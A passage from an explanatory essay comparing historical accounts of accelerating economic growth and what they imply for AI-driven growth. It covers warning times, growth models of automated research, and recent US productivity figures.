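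One can reach much the same position without choosing a model. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, growth has risen greatly over history for reasons that nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise. But this argument provides no estimate of when the rise would happen or how large it would be. The report also lists objections, including that 30% annual growth is far outside anything on record.

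The accounts differ more on how much warning there would be. Erdil estimated that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance, which today means less than a decade. He therefore thought we could infer little about the rest of the century from the absence of any sign of a transition. Hanson's transition would be faster still, with output doubling every year within about three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth.

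A smooth superexponential curve would give decades of warning. Starting from growth of 3.6% a year with a scale effect of 0.55 and no shocks, the growth rate would rise like this:

| World growth per year | Years after the start |
|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 30% | 44 |
| Infinite | 50 |

But the noisy-acceleration account doesn't require such a slow build-up. Christiano thought an automated part of the economy might double every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later about 10. The same two-sector arithmetic produces a transition between growth modes, so for AI the two accounts may imply nearly the same warning time.

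The accounts also disagree about what the slowdown since the 1960s means for future growth. If industry is a regime with a typical growth rate, there is no shortfall to recover from, and the best forecast for the next decade is growth at a similar rate. If the slowdown is a run of bad shocks in an accelerating process, growth should recover when the shocks fade, and on Roodman's equation its rate would roughly double. How soon this happens depends on how persistent the shocks are, which the record is too short to show.

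On Kremer's theory, falling population growth should slow economic growth unless something else can do the work of inventors. A reader of Erdil's essay suggested that AI could do this and return the economy to its old hyperbolic path. Erdil thought that AI would instead bring one more growth regime, which would last some number of doublings before returns diminished.

### From history to AI

Hanson, Erdil and Roodman all consider AI the most likely cause of a new acceleration. Erdil gave it a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition came within the next hundred years or so. He left the other 35% for technologies not yet visible, because the one responsible may not be growing especially fast today, just as industry was not in 1400.

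Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that no improvement in a single small sector could cause another jump in growth. Manufacturing is under a tenth of American output, so even a huge improvement in it would soon run into limits elsewhere. The scarce input everywhere is human time, since rich countries pay about two thirds of income directly in wages. Machines that could do most mental work would relieve that shortage, and factories can build machines much faster than parents can raise and educate children.

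Recent growth models also replace inventors with machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency gains as population growth, because they let the same computers run more AI researchers. Without those gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. The long-run record therefore matters to AI forecasts mainly as evidence that more researchers produce faster growth, as Kremer claimed about people.

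The models disagree about what happens when AI can do most tasks but not all of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit output. In their model, infinite productivity in everything that software now does would raise American output by at most about 2%, because software is about 2% of the economy. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of output would raise output by a little under 20%.

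They then simulated a future in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas and ideas speed up automation. In the simulation, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and these results depend on an unusual measurement. They estimated how many tasks firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they described as "heroic". On their estimates, machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that lower bound would fall to 0.1 points.

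Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth in a model where research in one sector helps research in others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough.

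So the dispute is largely about how fast the remaining tasks can be automated, and the historical record does not show this. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. They are less sure that automating research alone would be enough.

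Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a separate doubt about automated research. The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But researchers can work in parallel only if there are enough separate problems to divide among them, so the millionth AI researcher may add much less than these models imply. The paper still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

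Forecasts for the near term are just as far apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. One, based on work by Acemoglu, adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth for a decade. In another, based on an essay by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of this decade.

Models of this kind can also make the two accounts hard to tell apart. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, a single set of equations produces decades of gentle acceleration, then explosive growth when the last tasks are automated. That history could be described as either one accelerating process or a phase transition.

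### What current figures can show

American productivity growth has picked up, though not by enough to signal a new growth mode. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was up 2.1% from a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

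Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend in productivity. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) reports that US productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, although output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Annual figures are steadier, but they don't show an upward trend either. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the government's revised growth figures as 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025.

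Growth in total output, the variable in the superexponential formula, has changed even less. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked in American nonfarm businesses rose only 0.2%, so output in those businesses rose only 2.3%. The whole American economy grew at about the same rate in the 2010s. As in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, faster growth per worker has partly made up for slower growth in the number of workers.

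None of this can separate the two accounts. On the superexponential path in the table above, world growth would have risen from 3.6% in 2019 to about 4.2% in 2026. Average growth in Roodman's series rose from 3.1% a year in the 1990s to 3.9% in the 2000s and then fell to 3.6% in the 2010s, so a rise of that size could easily be noise. On the phase-transition account, growth would have no trend until perhaps a few years before a new mode takes over. An extra 0.12 points a year from AI would be too small to detect on either account.

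Two more doublings of output at 3% to 4% a year would count against continued acceleration, but they would take about 40 years, and a defender could still attribute the slow growth to low birth rates. A gradual climb to 5% and then 10% over several decades would be hard to explain as a regime with a typical growth rate. A sudden jump caused by AI would fit Erdil's account, but it would also fit Christiano's picture of a small automated sector outgrowing the rest of the economy. The growth rate after the jump would be more informative, because Erdil expects it to stay fairly steady for some number of doublings, whereas the superexponential formula predicts that it will rise with output until some limit intervenes.
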